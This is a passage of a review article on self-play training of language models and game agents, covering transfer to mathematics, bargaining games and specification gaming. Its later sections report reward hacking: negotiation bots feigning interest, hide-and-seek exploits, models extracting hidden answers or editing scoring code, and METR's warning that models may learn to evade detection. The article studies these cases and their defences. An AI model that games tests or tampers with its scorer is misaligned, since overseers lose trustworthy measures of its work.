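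The games against Mistral and Gemini are a better control. The model practised the same game in the same reply format, and its average didn't rise. If format alone produced SPIRAL's gains, these runs should have improved the average too. But both runs seem to have damaged the model in ways that could hide a gain from format. Its MATH500 score fell from 73.4 to 69.2 after training against Gemini and to 64.0 against Mistral. A model that loses nearly every game early on also gets almost no information about which moves are better.

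Two simpler controls would test the objection directly. One would keep the self-play games but give +1 to a randomly chosen player. The other would reward a model only for writing a complete, legal move, whatever the result of the game.

The differences between models support the sceptics' view. The three base models gained 8.0 to 10.5 points, while the three models that other developers had already trained to follow instructions or reason gained 1.4 to 2.0. We would expect this pattern if SPIRAL mainly teaches a base model to answer questions properly. Two of the three already-trained models started with high scores and had less room to improve, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 23.9, the lowest of the six.

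Lyu's findings, however, make boxing an unlikely explanation for most of the improvement, assuming that Qwen3-4B-Base was already boxing its answers as Lyu's base models were. SPIRAL's six mathematics tests require free-form answers, where Lyu found almost no gain from boxing, yet the model gained an average of 10.5 points on them. Learning to stop writing might explain more of the gain. In the games, the untrained model wrote an average of 4,061 tokens of reasoning per turn, which fell to 1,609 by step 128. If it also wrote too much on mathematics problems, it may have reached the length limit before finishing some answers. Counting the finished answers before and after training would show whether it did.

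The researchers' most direct evidence for transfer comes from using GPT-4.1 to find recurring reasoning patterns in 290 poker games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of games and 71% of solutions, expected-value calculations in 78% and 28%, and pattern recognition in 35% and 45%. The researchers call these figures transfer rates, but they measure only how common each pattern was in the two settings. A model could have learned case-by-case analysis from its original training data, before SPIRAL. The researchers also told GPT-4.1 in its prompt that patterns found in both domains "show transfer". Comparing these frequencies with those of the models trained by imitation or against fixed opponents would be more informative.

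### GameSmith and the search for a replication

No one appears to have published an exact independent replication of SPIRAL. *Stratagem* (2026) isn't an independent check because it builds a new method on SPIRAL's training loop. The closest work to a replication is a set of comparisons in *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used Qwen3-4B-Base, the model with SPIRAL's largest gain.

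They had a language model write 26 new zero-sum games within fixed templates based on SPIRAL's three. The code that assigns rewards was off limits to the model. A second model from a different family then programmed each game independently from the written rules, and the researchers rejected any game for which the two versions disagreed about a result. The student model first imitated Qwen3-32B playing these games against itself, then learned from its own self-play. These are the averages over 13 reasoning tests:

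| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitation of SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| Imitation of the same teacher on reasoning problems that aren't games | 60.8 |
| Imitation of the larger collection of games | 62.5 |
| The larger collection, then self-play | 64.9 |

Training a model to imitate a teacher on SPIRAL's games worked no better than training it to imitate the same teacher on a similar amount of data from other problems. This suggests that most of the 15-point gain came from copying how a stronger model reasons rather than from the games themselves. But the larger collection of games did 1.9 points better than the original three, and the gains grew with the number of game types, so the content of the games may matter somewhat.

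Self-play added 2.4 points, far less than in SPIRAL, though here it started from a much stronger model. As with SPAG, imitation produced most of the improvement. Li and colleagues didn't design their experiment to test the rival account. Their comparison with other reasoning problems covers only imitation, so it doesn't show what reinforcement learning on those problems would have added.

They also found a practical limit to SPIRAL's baselines. With hundreds of game variants, training returns to each one only a few times, so a running average for each variant and role rarely settles. Their alternative plays every chosen game several times and combines the results with a prediction from the rest of the collection:

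$$b=\frac{K\,\bar y+\kappa\,m}{K+\kappa}$$

Here $\bar y$ is the average result from the same seat in the batch's other $K$ games of that kind, and $m$ is the result that a simple model predicts from the game's rules, its size and the player's seat. The constant $\kappa$ sets the weight of the prediction. With five games, $K$ is 4, and the researchers also set $\kappa$ to 4. If the other four results average +0.5 and the prediction is +0.1, the baseline is +0.3. The researchers report that self-play worked better with this baseline than with SPIRAL's.

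### Inside a model trained on tic-tac-toe

If tic-tac-toe teaches strategic reasoning, a trained model might represent strategic ideas more clearly than an untrained one. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, looked for such a change. Tan also co-wrote SPIRAL.

Their models learned from solved positions rather than self-play. A program listed all 5,478 legal positions in tic-tac-toe and found the best moves in each by minimax, which searches every continuation to the end of the game. Three small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters then trained on single positions with GRPO, with equal rewards for a legal move, the required format and a best move. These labels are more accurate than SPIRAL's, which can reward a mistake if the player wins by luck. The experiment didn't include mathematics tests, so it is evidence about what a model learns from the game, not about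 transfer to mathematics.

The largest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, chose a best move in 8.0% of test positions before training and 75.6% after. It hadn't simply memorized the answers, since it scored 71.9% on new positions and 72.9% on old ones when all rotations and reflections of the test positions were excluded from training.

But the model didn't consistently treat a rotated board as the same problem. On pairs of unfamiliar boards that differed only by rotation or reflection and had a single best move, it chose matching moves 62.7% of the time, while a player that applied the symmetry would do so every time. Its accuracy also fell to 50.3% when the prompt drew the board in text characters instead of describing it row by row.

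The first of three methods used in the internal analysis was a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features. Nagar and Tan arranged the positions according to these features and measured how clearly different kinds of position separated. In a middle layer, separation by stage of the game rose from 274 to 2,330 over training. Separation by strategic situation, such as having to block a threat, rose only from 82 to 194, and separation by symmetry fell from 26 to 12.

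The second method was a set of probes, simple classifiers that try to read a property directly from the model's activity. On their scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Property | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stage of the game | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Strategic situation | 0.686 | 0.684 |
| Symmetry | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The untrained model already represented the facts stated in the prompt, and training didn't make the strategic ones any easier to read.

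To find which layers determine the model's move, the researchers copied activity from one position into another with a different best move. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model play the other position's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 10 without the change. Copying activity at three earlier layers had no effect. Most of the reorganization happened in the middle layers, so it may not determine the move.

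Nagar and Tan conclude that the model got better at using information already in the prompt, without forming new strategic concepts. A serious objection is that the probes read the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before it writes any reasoning, so they would miss a threat that the model works out while writing. The researchers acknowledge that they could have missed such reasoning. In some written answers, the model does plan a move or two ahead, although it also misdescribes the board. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a stored understanding of tic-tac-toe than against reasoning in general, and they apply only to very small models.

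### Illegal moves and win rates

Nagar and Tan also had the 1.5-billion-parameter model play complete games, in which an illegal or unreadable move meant an immediate loss. The untrained version forfeited 121 of its 160 games this way, while the trained version forfeited none of its 154. In completed games, 77% of the trained version's moves were optimal. Training raised the model's Elo rating from 1287 to 1525. The trained version drew all 16 games against one of the faster commercial models but lost 84 games to stronger models. If each move had an independent 77% chance of being optimal, a player would make four moves without a mistake only 35% of the time.

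The rating combines two improvements, fewer forfeits and better moves. If a model forfeits a share $f$ of its games and wins a share $w$ of the others, its overall win rate is $(1-f)\,w$. Suppose training ends the forfeits and raises the win rate in the remaining games to $w'$. The total gain is then

$$w'-(1-f)\,w=f\,w+(w'-w)$$

The first term comes from ending forfeits and the second from better play. With 121 forfeits in 160 games, $f$ is 0.756, so ending them would roughly quadruple the win rate even if the model played no better. For example, if $w$ were 40% and $w'$ were 50%, the overall win rate would rise from about 10% to 50%, and about 30 of those 40 points would come from ending forfeits. The published results don't include $w$, so the actual split is unknown. The games a weak model completes may also be unusual, for instance because the opponent made an illegal move first.

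Nagar and Tan numbered the squares 1 to 9 for X and 10 to 18 for O, which made legal moves harder to produce. A model playing O that picked the centre but wrote 5 instead of 14 would have made an illegal move. A player choosing legal moves at random would still often be correct. In positions with five or more legal moves, it would find a best move 39.2% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the trained model. With one or two legal moves, the figures are 76.0% and 83.1%.

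SPIRAL's game results probably have the same problem. At the start of training, self-play games lasted an average of 1.69 moves, but nobody can win tic-tac-toe before the fifth move, and a hand of Kuhn Poker takes at least two. Many games must have ended early, most likely because of invalid replies. Win rates against Gemini-2.0-Flash also suggest this:

| Player | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn Poker | Pig Dice | Average of six games |
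|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 24.5% | 31.3% | – | – |
| Untrained base model | 17.5% | 21.5% | 0.2% | 18.7% |
| SPIRAL, tic-tac-toe only | 56.6% | 24.4% | 97.6% | 52.9% |
| SPIRAL, all three games | 54.3% | 53.9% | 99.8% | 59.5% |
| Instruction-tuned model, no game training | 52.7% | 48.5% | 97.6% | 57.6% |

The untrained model did worse than random play at tic-tac-toe and poker. In Pig Dice, which no model had trained on, practice at tic-tac-toe raised the win rate from 0.2% to 97.6%. Tic-tac-toe has no dice, so the model had probably learned to give valid replies. Pig Dice accounts for about 17 of the 41 points that SPIRAL added to the average. The instruction-tuned model came within two points of SPIRAL's average without any game training. GRPO's improvement on unseen word games in *Playpen* also depended heavily on one game with a strict format.

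Some of SPIRAL's improvement does look like better play. By step 128, games lasted 7.6 moves on average, so most early endings had presumably stopped. The average win rate against Gemini on the three training games then rose from 28.5% to 67.4% by step 400, although the results may come from very few games, since most of the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth. The trained model also did better than the imitation model on larger versions of its games, such as five-by-five tic-tac-toe (27.3% versus 17.8%) and poker with five cards (50.1% versus 28.6%).

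A fairer baseline would be an untrained model that can choose only among legal moves. Nagar and Tan forced their untrained models to use the required answer template, but the models could still name illegal squares. Even with the template, best-move accuracy was no higher than 8.0%, which they take as evidence that format doesn't explain the gains. When asked only for a legal move, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave one just 11.7% of the time.

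## Bargaining: what self-play yields when both players can gain

SPIRAL's trading game rewarded only winning, but other bargaining games reward each player for what it gets. A player then has reason both to reach a deal and to come out ahead, and researchers can shift the balance between the two by changing the rewards.

### Deal or No Deal and the drift from English

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced a game in which two players divide a collection of five to seven items, made up of books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items, and the whole collection is worth 10 points to each player. The players exchange messages, and then each separately states the division they agreed on. If the statements match, each player scores the value of the items it receives. Otherwise both score zero.

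The researchers, most of them at Facebook, first trained a small neural network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then used reinforcement learning to raise its score. When they updated both players during this second stage, the messages drifted away from human language. Language Log took the title of its post *balls have zero to me to me to me to me to* from a message one program sent the other.

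In The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language*, Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, gives the reason: "There was no reward to sticking to English language." The score depends only on the final division, so every conversation that leads to the same division earns the same points. If an odd phrase happens to come before a good deal, training makes the speaker more likely to repeat it, and the listener learns how to respond. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) calls the result pragmatic drift, in which two players adapt to each other in ways that work only within the pair. The researchers wanted bots that could talk to people, according to The Independent, and did not stop the programs in a panic, as some reports claimed.

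Lewis and colleagues limited the drift by updating only one player and keeping its partner fixed as the model that had imitated people. They also made one update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement-learning updates. Some drift remained, since the updated model predicted human messages slightly less well than the imitation model. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* uses a stricter method, in which a pretrained language model writes the possible messages and the game results affect only the choice among them.

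The fixed partner caused a different problem. The models often just rephrased the same demand, which worked better on the fixed partner than on people. The trained model beat the fixed partner by an average of 7.1 points to 4.2, but against people it averaged 4.3, less than the imitation model's 4.7. Only 67.3% of its games with people ended in a deal, compared with 76.5% of the imitation model's. A version that also simulated the rest of the conversation before each message outscored people by 4.6 to 4.2, and Facebook's *deal or no deal training ai bots to negotiate* described it as matching human negotiators. Both averages were low, however, because only 57.2% of its games ended in a deal.

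The models also learned to feign interest. In one game, the model asked for four books that were worth nothing to it, gave them up as a concession and scored the full 10 points.

### One division under three payoffs

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, changed the payoffs and left the rest of the game almost untouched. If $X$ is the value of a player's own items and $Y$ the value of the other player's, the player receives

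$$R=X+\lambda Y$$

With $\lambda=0$, this is the original, partly competitive game. With $\lambda=1$, both players receive the combined total, so the game is cooperative. With $\lambda=-1$, each player receives its lead over the other, so the game is zero-sum.

One of the dialogues that Lewis and colleagues published shows the difference. A model and a person had to divide one book, one hat and three balls. The model valued the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the balls at 0. The person valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. They agreed on the division in the first row, and the other rows show alternatives. Each cell gives the model's payoff first:

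| Division | Partly competitive | Cooperative | Zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model takes book and hat, person takes balls | 10 / 6 | 16 / 16 | +4 / −4 |
| Model takes book and balls, person takes hat | 6 / 1 | 7 / 7 | +5 / −5 |
| Model takes hat, person takes book and balls | 4 / 9 | 13 / 13 | −5 / +5 |
| No agreement | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The first division is the best under cooperative payoffs, because each item goes to whoever values it more. Under zero-sum payoffs, the model does better with the second division, where it gives up a hat worth 4 points to keep the person from getting three balls that are worth nothing to the model. Both players end up with fewer items they want, but the model's lead grows from 4 points to 5.

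Cooperative payoffs give both players the same score, so the label can't show whose messages helped. Zero-sum payoffs separate the players unless the division is exactly even, but the label no longer measures how much they gained together. Zero-sum scoring also removes most of the reason to make a deal, because a player who expects to end up behind should refuse and take zero. If both players knew all the values, they could agree only on an even division, which would give each a score of zero. Liao and colleagues also cite a classic result in economics that communication is not useful between fully rational players in a two-player zero-sum game.

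### Playing, filtering and imitating

Liao and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 separately under each payoff, in up to ten rounds:

1. Two copies of the model play 500 games, which produce 1,000 records, one from each player's side.
2. A program calculates the average of the 1,000 scores and keeps the records that scored above it.
3. The model learns to imitate the records that remain.
4. The updated model plays the next 500 games.

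This is behavioural cloning with a threshold that rises as the model improves. If the average score in the partly competitive game is 5.8, the program keeps both players' records from a 10–6 deal but only the higher scorer's from a 4–9 deal. The zero-sum game had so few positive scores that the researchers also kept zero-scoring records in which the players had reached a valid agreement.

The model improved greatly in the two games that allow joint gains:

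| Payoffs | Partner | Average before training | Highest average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly competitive | Itself | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Partly competitive | People | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative | Itself | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Cooperative | People | 4.6 | 11.6 |

The highest possible averages in self-play are 7.5 in the partly competitive game and 15 in the cooperative one. GPT-4 without this training averaged 4.3 and 8.8. Untrained GPT-3.5 did much better with people in the cooperative game because they guided it, for example by suggesting which items to propose.

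In the partly competitive game, nearly all the improvement came from reaching more deals. The share of self-play games that ended in agreement rose from 6.8% to 96.4%. Dividing the average scores by these shares gives about 6 points per deal both before and after training. In games with people, the scores of completed deals showed no upward trend over the rounds. Cooperative deals did improve, from about 10 points to 13 by the same rough calculation. Liao and colleagues think the model mainly learned to follow the rules and stop inventing items, and learned little about negotiating.

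The scores with people show that the language remained usable. Conversations grew longer in the cooperative game, and shorter and less varied in the partly competitive one. The researchers suggest that ten rounds may be too few for the language to drift seriously, or that better language models are less prone to drift. False or contradictory messages fell from 27% to 6% in the partly competitive game. But this measure counts both lies about a player's values and honest mistakes about the items, so deliberate deception may not have become rarer.

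### Why zero-sum self-play needs an outside opponent

In the zero-sum game, the two players' payoffs from any deal are $X-Y$ and $Y-X$, so their average is zero in every round, however well the model plays. To measure progress, Liao and colleagues therefore had each round's model play 100 games against GPT-4. They found no significant improvement, and in preliminary games with people the model failed to reach a deal about 95% of the time.

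Agreements in self-play nevertheless became more common. The model had learned to submit the other player's items instead of its own. In the example above, the model should claim the book and hat, and its partner the three balls. If two copies swap their claims, the claims still cover the whole collection, and the program accepts the deal. If only the model swaps, both players claim the balls, nobody claims the book or hat, and both score zero. Like the drifted English, swapping works only with a partner that does the same. The researchers attribute the swapping to the small number of positive scores, which let a few odd successes shape the training.

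Competitive bargaining also caused problems in continuous training. In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by self-play on a trading game in which the player with the more valuable goods wins. With existing methods, training reward and game length rose, but the win rate against a fixed Gemini model fell. Wins and losses cancel out in self-play, so the higher reward probably came from something else, such as the separate reward for correct formatting.

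The researchers traced the decline to games that nearly all ended the same way. SPIRAL's role baselines then settle at the usual result, which leaves the model almost nothing to learn from. Their method, DEPT, detects this and changes the baseline. It compares common results with the highest average result so far and rare ones with the lowest. Suppose those averages have ranged from −0.4 to +0.4 and almost every game is now a draw. At full strength, DEPT scores a draw as −0.4 instead of 0, and a rare win as +1.4 instead of +1.

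Against three outside models, the DEPT player won an average of 32.4% of trading games, compared with 16.8% for SPIRAL's ordinary self-play method and 1.0% for the untrained model. Ordinary self-play therefore still improved the model, even though the model lost some of its earlier progress.

### The first few deals

GPT-3.5 had barely enough early successes to learn from. At an agreement rate of 6.8%, 500 games produce 34 deals and at most 68 records with any points. The average score was below 1 and point values are whole numbers, so the first-round filter kept every record that scored any points.

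Two open models, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, got too few non-zero scores in the first round to improve. If every game scores zero, no game record is above the average, so the model has none to imitate. Better instructions might not have helped the open models, since ten alternative prompts made little difference to GPT-3.5's low starting score.

Negotiations by people or another model can supply the first successes. After imitating 300 successful human negotiations from the 2017 data, GPT-3.5 averaged 4.8 points against people, almost as high as the best average from self-play alone. Two rounds of self-play then raised its average to 5.7. When the examples came from GPT-4 instead, two rounds raised the average from 4.2 to 5.8, but a third lowered it to 3.6. These averages are uncertain because people played 1,175 games in total against more than 20 versions of the model.

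Another solution is to score every attempt, even when the players don't agree. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) used a rule that divides items in proportion to the players' requests whenever they together ask for more than there is, so both players learn something from every round.

### Greedy and trusting players

In the game Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each of several rounds. A hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors determines which player values each coin at 10 points and which at 1. The players exchange messages and then submit their requests. If the player with the higher value always takes all the coins, the pair earns 100 points per round, or 50 each on average.

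Models trained by self-play on their own scores in Trust-and-Split learned to request all the coins. When both players do this, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other. The average is 27.5, exactly what the trained players scored. GPT-3.5 had learned to make deals in Deal or No Deal under a similarly selfish payoff, probably because the rules differ. Two players who both demand everything score zero in Deal or No Deal, but in Trust-and-Split they still share the coins. This sharing makes it easier to start learning, but it also reduces the penalty for greed.

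When Piche and colleagues rewarded each player with the sum of both scores, as in the cooperative version of Deal or No Deal, the average score rose to 49.9. But these players scored only 17.5 against greedy players, which scored 50.6. In cooperative self-play, a model never plays against a selfish partner, so training never rewards it for resisting one.

A method called Advantage Alignment reduced this weakness. For a move at time $t$, it replaces player 1's usual training score $A^1_t$ with

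$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k$$

Here $A^1$ and $A^2$ measure how much better than expected a move turned out for each player, $\gamma$ gives older moves less weight, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. Much like tit for tat, training favours moves that also help player 2 when player 1 has recently done well (a positive sum) and moves that hurt player 2 when player 1 has done badly (a negative sum). Players trained this way averaged 41.6 with each other and lost narrowly to greedy ones, 26.2 to 30.0. The method isn't reliable yet, since two of the eight training runs still produced greedy players, and all three runs with another model, Olmo 3, broke down.

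Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained sellers against fixed OpenAI models instead of using self-play. A seller's score was its share of the value it could have gained, or −0.3 if there was no deal. Against buyers not used in training, the score of a seller with 31 billion parameters rose by 0.078, while that of a seller with 2.3 billion rose by only 0.001. Tripling the learning rate increased the smaller seller's gain to about 0.04, so the training settings partly explain why it had barely improved.

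At ten times the original rate, the small seller gained 0.050, mostly against the test buyer that also came from OpenAI. Its language also deteriorated, and 91.6% of its messages to buyers contained stray fragments of the code it used to submit offers. A fixed partner alone didn't keep the language natural, because the reward penalized code that the program couldn't read but not clumsy messages.

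## Hide-and-seek and computer chess: players that win by exploiting the environment

Bargaining programs drifted away from English because their score didn't depend on wording. More generally, a player can earn points in ways the designer never wanted to reward. *Specification gaming*, a 2020 post by Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, covers three faults that allow this. The rule for scoring outcomes can fail to capture what the designer intended, the simulator can contain a bug, and the player can interfere with the program that keeps score.

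### Three faults and one wrong lesson

A rule that rewards an outcome can miss what its designers intended. The designers of one Lego task wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for holding the red block with the block's bottom face more than 3 cm high. The robot turned the block upside down instead. In a boat-racing game, a program earned points for hitting green blocks along the track, so it went in circles and hit the same ones repeatedly.

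*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples of the other two faults. In one simulator, virtual creatures bred for jumping knocked two corners of their bodies together, which caused an error that threw them into the air. In another experiment, programs earned marks for matching target outputs stored in text files. One program deleted the files, and the test then gave perfect marks to it and all its competitors.

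In all these cases, the label is correct under the rule but teaches the system the wrong behaviour. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out that training reinforces this behaviour just as it would reinforce a real solution.

More data doesn't help here, although it did help with the mislabelled moves in Nim. Suppose honest play wins half its games and an exploit wins 90%. In paired trials, the exploit wins while honest play loses in 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. The exploit therefore wins 90% of decisive pairs, a clearer signal than the 83% for the better Nim opening, so playing more games only makes the preference for the exploit more certain.

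Using human judges doesn't remove the problem. Krakovna describes a robot that learned to fool its evaluator by hovering between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. Exploits can also be hard to tell from good ideas. AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol surprised experts too, and Krakovna concedes that there is no objective way to separate the two kinds of surprise.

### Six stages of hide-and-seek

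In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of simulated players to play hide-and-seek. Each team had one to three players, and the arena had movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Players could move, grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. After that, the hiders received +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Players also lost 10 points for going too far outside the arena. They received no reward for using boxes or ramps.

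The players learned by self-play with PPO, the policy-gradient algorithm, and went through six stages:

| Stage | New strategy | Total games before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | – |
| 2 | Hiders build forts from locked boxes | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers climb into the forts with ramps | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million |
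| 5 | Seekers "surf" to the forts on top of boxes | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building a fort | 458 million |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which puts the fifth stage slightly later, at almost 390 million. The counts are approximate. Baker and colleagues report that their default model took 132.3 million games, or 34 hours of training, to reach the fourth stage.

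Box surfing is possible because the simulator lets a player move by applying a force to itself, even when it isn't touching the ground. A seeker can therefore use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, grab the box and ride it across the arena. The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last, and about 270 million more games passed before surfing appeared.

Both teams found other faults, including two simulator bugs. Packt Hub reports that seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at an angle that launched them upward. Hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them through walls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek*. Hiders also exploited a gap in the rules. When there was no penalty for leaving the arena, they occasionally took a box and ran away with it forever. No player seems to have interfered with the scoring program, presumably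 because moving, grabbing and locking gave them no way to reach it.

In a variant of the game, a patch changed an exploit without removing it. Three hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from two seekers, and the researchers hoped they would build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders used the preparation period, when the seekers could not move, to push them into a corner and box them in. Hiders were penalised for going too close to the walls, but only after this period. When the researchers extended the penalty to the whole game, the hiders stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers from a distance with a long box. This still worked, though it took twice as long to appear.

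### How competition speeds the search

As an opponent learns, it closes off ordinary ways of winning, which makes the remaining ones more valuable. Suppose each game ends in a win (+1) or a loss (−1), and seekers who use ramps win 60% of the time. Their average score is +0.2, so an accidental win by surfing scores 0.8 above average. If the hiders then lock the ramps and the seekers' win rate drops to 5%, the average falls to −0.9 and the same accident scores 1.9 above it. Training now reinforces surfing more than twice as strongly. If the hiders had never learned to lock ramps, the seekers would have had little reason to surf.

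Self-play can also push language models to exploit their environment. In their Challenger and Solver game, Kuba and colleagues relied on the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model, partly to stop the Challenger from winning with meaningless text.

Competition can also correct a fault if the rules let the other side respond. Hiders could stop seekers from surfing on boxes by locking them, but seekers can do little about a ramp that has left the arena.

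Baker and colleagues compared competition with methods that reward exploration, but they looked at how players and objects moved and didn't measure whether competition finds bugs faster than other training. The jumping creatures show that a program can find a simulator bug without an opponent. A direct test would be to plant several bugs in one simulator, then train some seekers against hiders that learn and others against hiders that don't.

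### Language models with access to the game's files

A language model playing on a computer may have more options than a hide-and-seek player. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models told to beat a chess engine. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, write that the models had access to the full code and that a language model evaluated their play. In such a setting, a model can attack the software that runs the game instead of outplaying the engine. The study tested what existing models tend to do without training them on the game, so it doesn't show what they would learn from self-play at chess.

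Roth and colleagues object that a study of this kind covers a single game and depends on a judge that can make mistakes. They instead planted loopholes in 21 text games, so that a program could detect exactly when a model used one. They tested 12 models, again without training, in runs of three consecutive games:

| Planted loophole | Games that had it | Average share of runs in which models used it |
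|---|---|---|
| A file containing the answer | 13 | 12.7% |
| A bug in the game's code | 5 | 34.8% |
| A file with the opponent's instructions | 8 | 17.5% |
| A file that adds text to what the opponent sees | 8 | 3.8% |

The overall average was 17.2%, and individual models ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%. In separate experiments with three puzzles, most models used loopholes more often as the puzzles got harder. Explicitly forbidding loopholes reduced their use but didn't eliminate it. In runs of ten Wordle games, models often played several games before their first exploit, then almost always repeated it.

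These figures don't measure deliberate cheating, because opening the answer file counted as an exploit even if the model was only curious, and the instructions in the main test didn't forbid opening it. However, some written reasoning shows models acknowledging the rules before breaking them.

Even if a model rarely uses an exploit at first, its use could grow quickly in training. Suppose a model uses an exploit in 17% of games and always wins with it, but wins 52% of the games it plays honestly. The exploit then accounts for 0.17/(0.17 + 0.83 × 0.52) = 28% of its wins. If the model learns to copy its winning games exactly, it uses the exploit in 28% of all games after one round, 43% after two and 59% after three.

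### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

Exploits can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with 50% reliability. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

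| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though the model's behaviour is the same in every row. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most.

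GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard software. METR says prompts and task wording can affect this rate. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Keeping the scorer out of reach

Developers can run the scoring program where the players can't change it. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested this with two fairly small language models that wrote code to improve other machine-learning models. The models tried to change the scoring code in half of the runs where it was editable, and succeeded each time. No attempt succeeded when the researchers scored the work with a separate, untouched copy, but the median run took 25 to 31% longer.

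The result is strong evidence that the protection works but weaker evidence about how often models cheat, because any change to the scoring file counted as an attempt, whatever its purpose. The rate was also exactly half for both models, and each model ran in two versions, so perhaps one version always edited the file and the other never did. In a separate trial, scripted attacks could still read the test answers when only the scorer was protected, until the researchers blocked access to the answers too.

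Stricter isolation can make honest work harder. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) found that hiding the tests for programming tasks cut successful cheating to nearly zero but lowered performance on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Letting models read the tests but not edit them restored that performance, although some models could still write code that worked only for the test cases.

If players need file access, the builder can compare the files before and after each run. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used this method to detect tampering during training and subtracted a penalty from the reward. Real performance recovered and kept improving. Removing exploits from the examples that the model imitated before reinforcement learning also worked, which could help the many methods that start by imitating won games.

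None of this fixes a bad outcome rule or a simulator bug. *BenchShield* (2026) notes that a trusted program can accurately report the result of an inadequate test. The hide-and-seek players couldn't reach the scorer, but they still found many ways to exploit their environment.

### Reading won games

People can often recognise an exploit as soon as they see it. In the experiment with the deleted target files, researchers inspected the programs with perfect scores and found them plainly broken. In another experiment collected by Lehman and colleagues, some creatures seemed to jump nearly ten times as well as before. Watching them showed that they were tall poles that fell over and swung their feet into the air.

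The sample has to be large enough to catch a rare exploit. If 1% of won games contain one, reading 100 random wins gives a 63% chance of seeing at least one, and reading 300 gives a 95% chance. If 0.1% contain one, reading 300 gives a 26% chance. A single sample early in training isn't enough, since box surfing appeared in hide-and-seek only after the first 300 million games.

Developers use language models to extend the search for exploits. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge model that examines passing solutions and gives exploits no reward. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an agent that attacks each environment before training, and the environment is repaired after each round until the agent finds no more exploits. Both reports describe what developers did and are not controlled tests. A policy that trains for longer may also find an exploit that the attacking agent missed.

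Models may keep exploiting their environments even when observers see fewer exploits. METR warns that if future models misbehave much less often in ways it can see, they may have learned to evade detection.

### Varying the rules

Changing a detail that should be irrelevant can expose a player that depends on it. In an experiment on learning which foods were safe, food and poison always alternated. The evolved networks ignored what the objects were and ate every other one. Randomising the order solved the problem.

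The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to remove digital organisms that had evolved to reproduce faster, so he measured them in a separate test environment. They evolved to recognise its fixed inputs and stop reproducing there. When he varied the inputs, they began using their speed-enhancing behaviour only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance. He solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates across generations in the main environment.

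Random layouts alone may not help. In hide-and-seek, all six stages appeared only in versions with randomly placed walls, and without walls the players never got past the fourth. The variety helped them learn the strategies that led to box surfing. A more useful test is to change the feature the builder suspects, for example by stopping players from moving a box while standing on it, and see how far the seekers' win rate falls.

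Programming each game twice, as GameSmith did, can reveal ordinary coding errors but not a mistake in the written rules, because both versions would contain it.

### Watching for sudden changes

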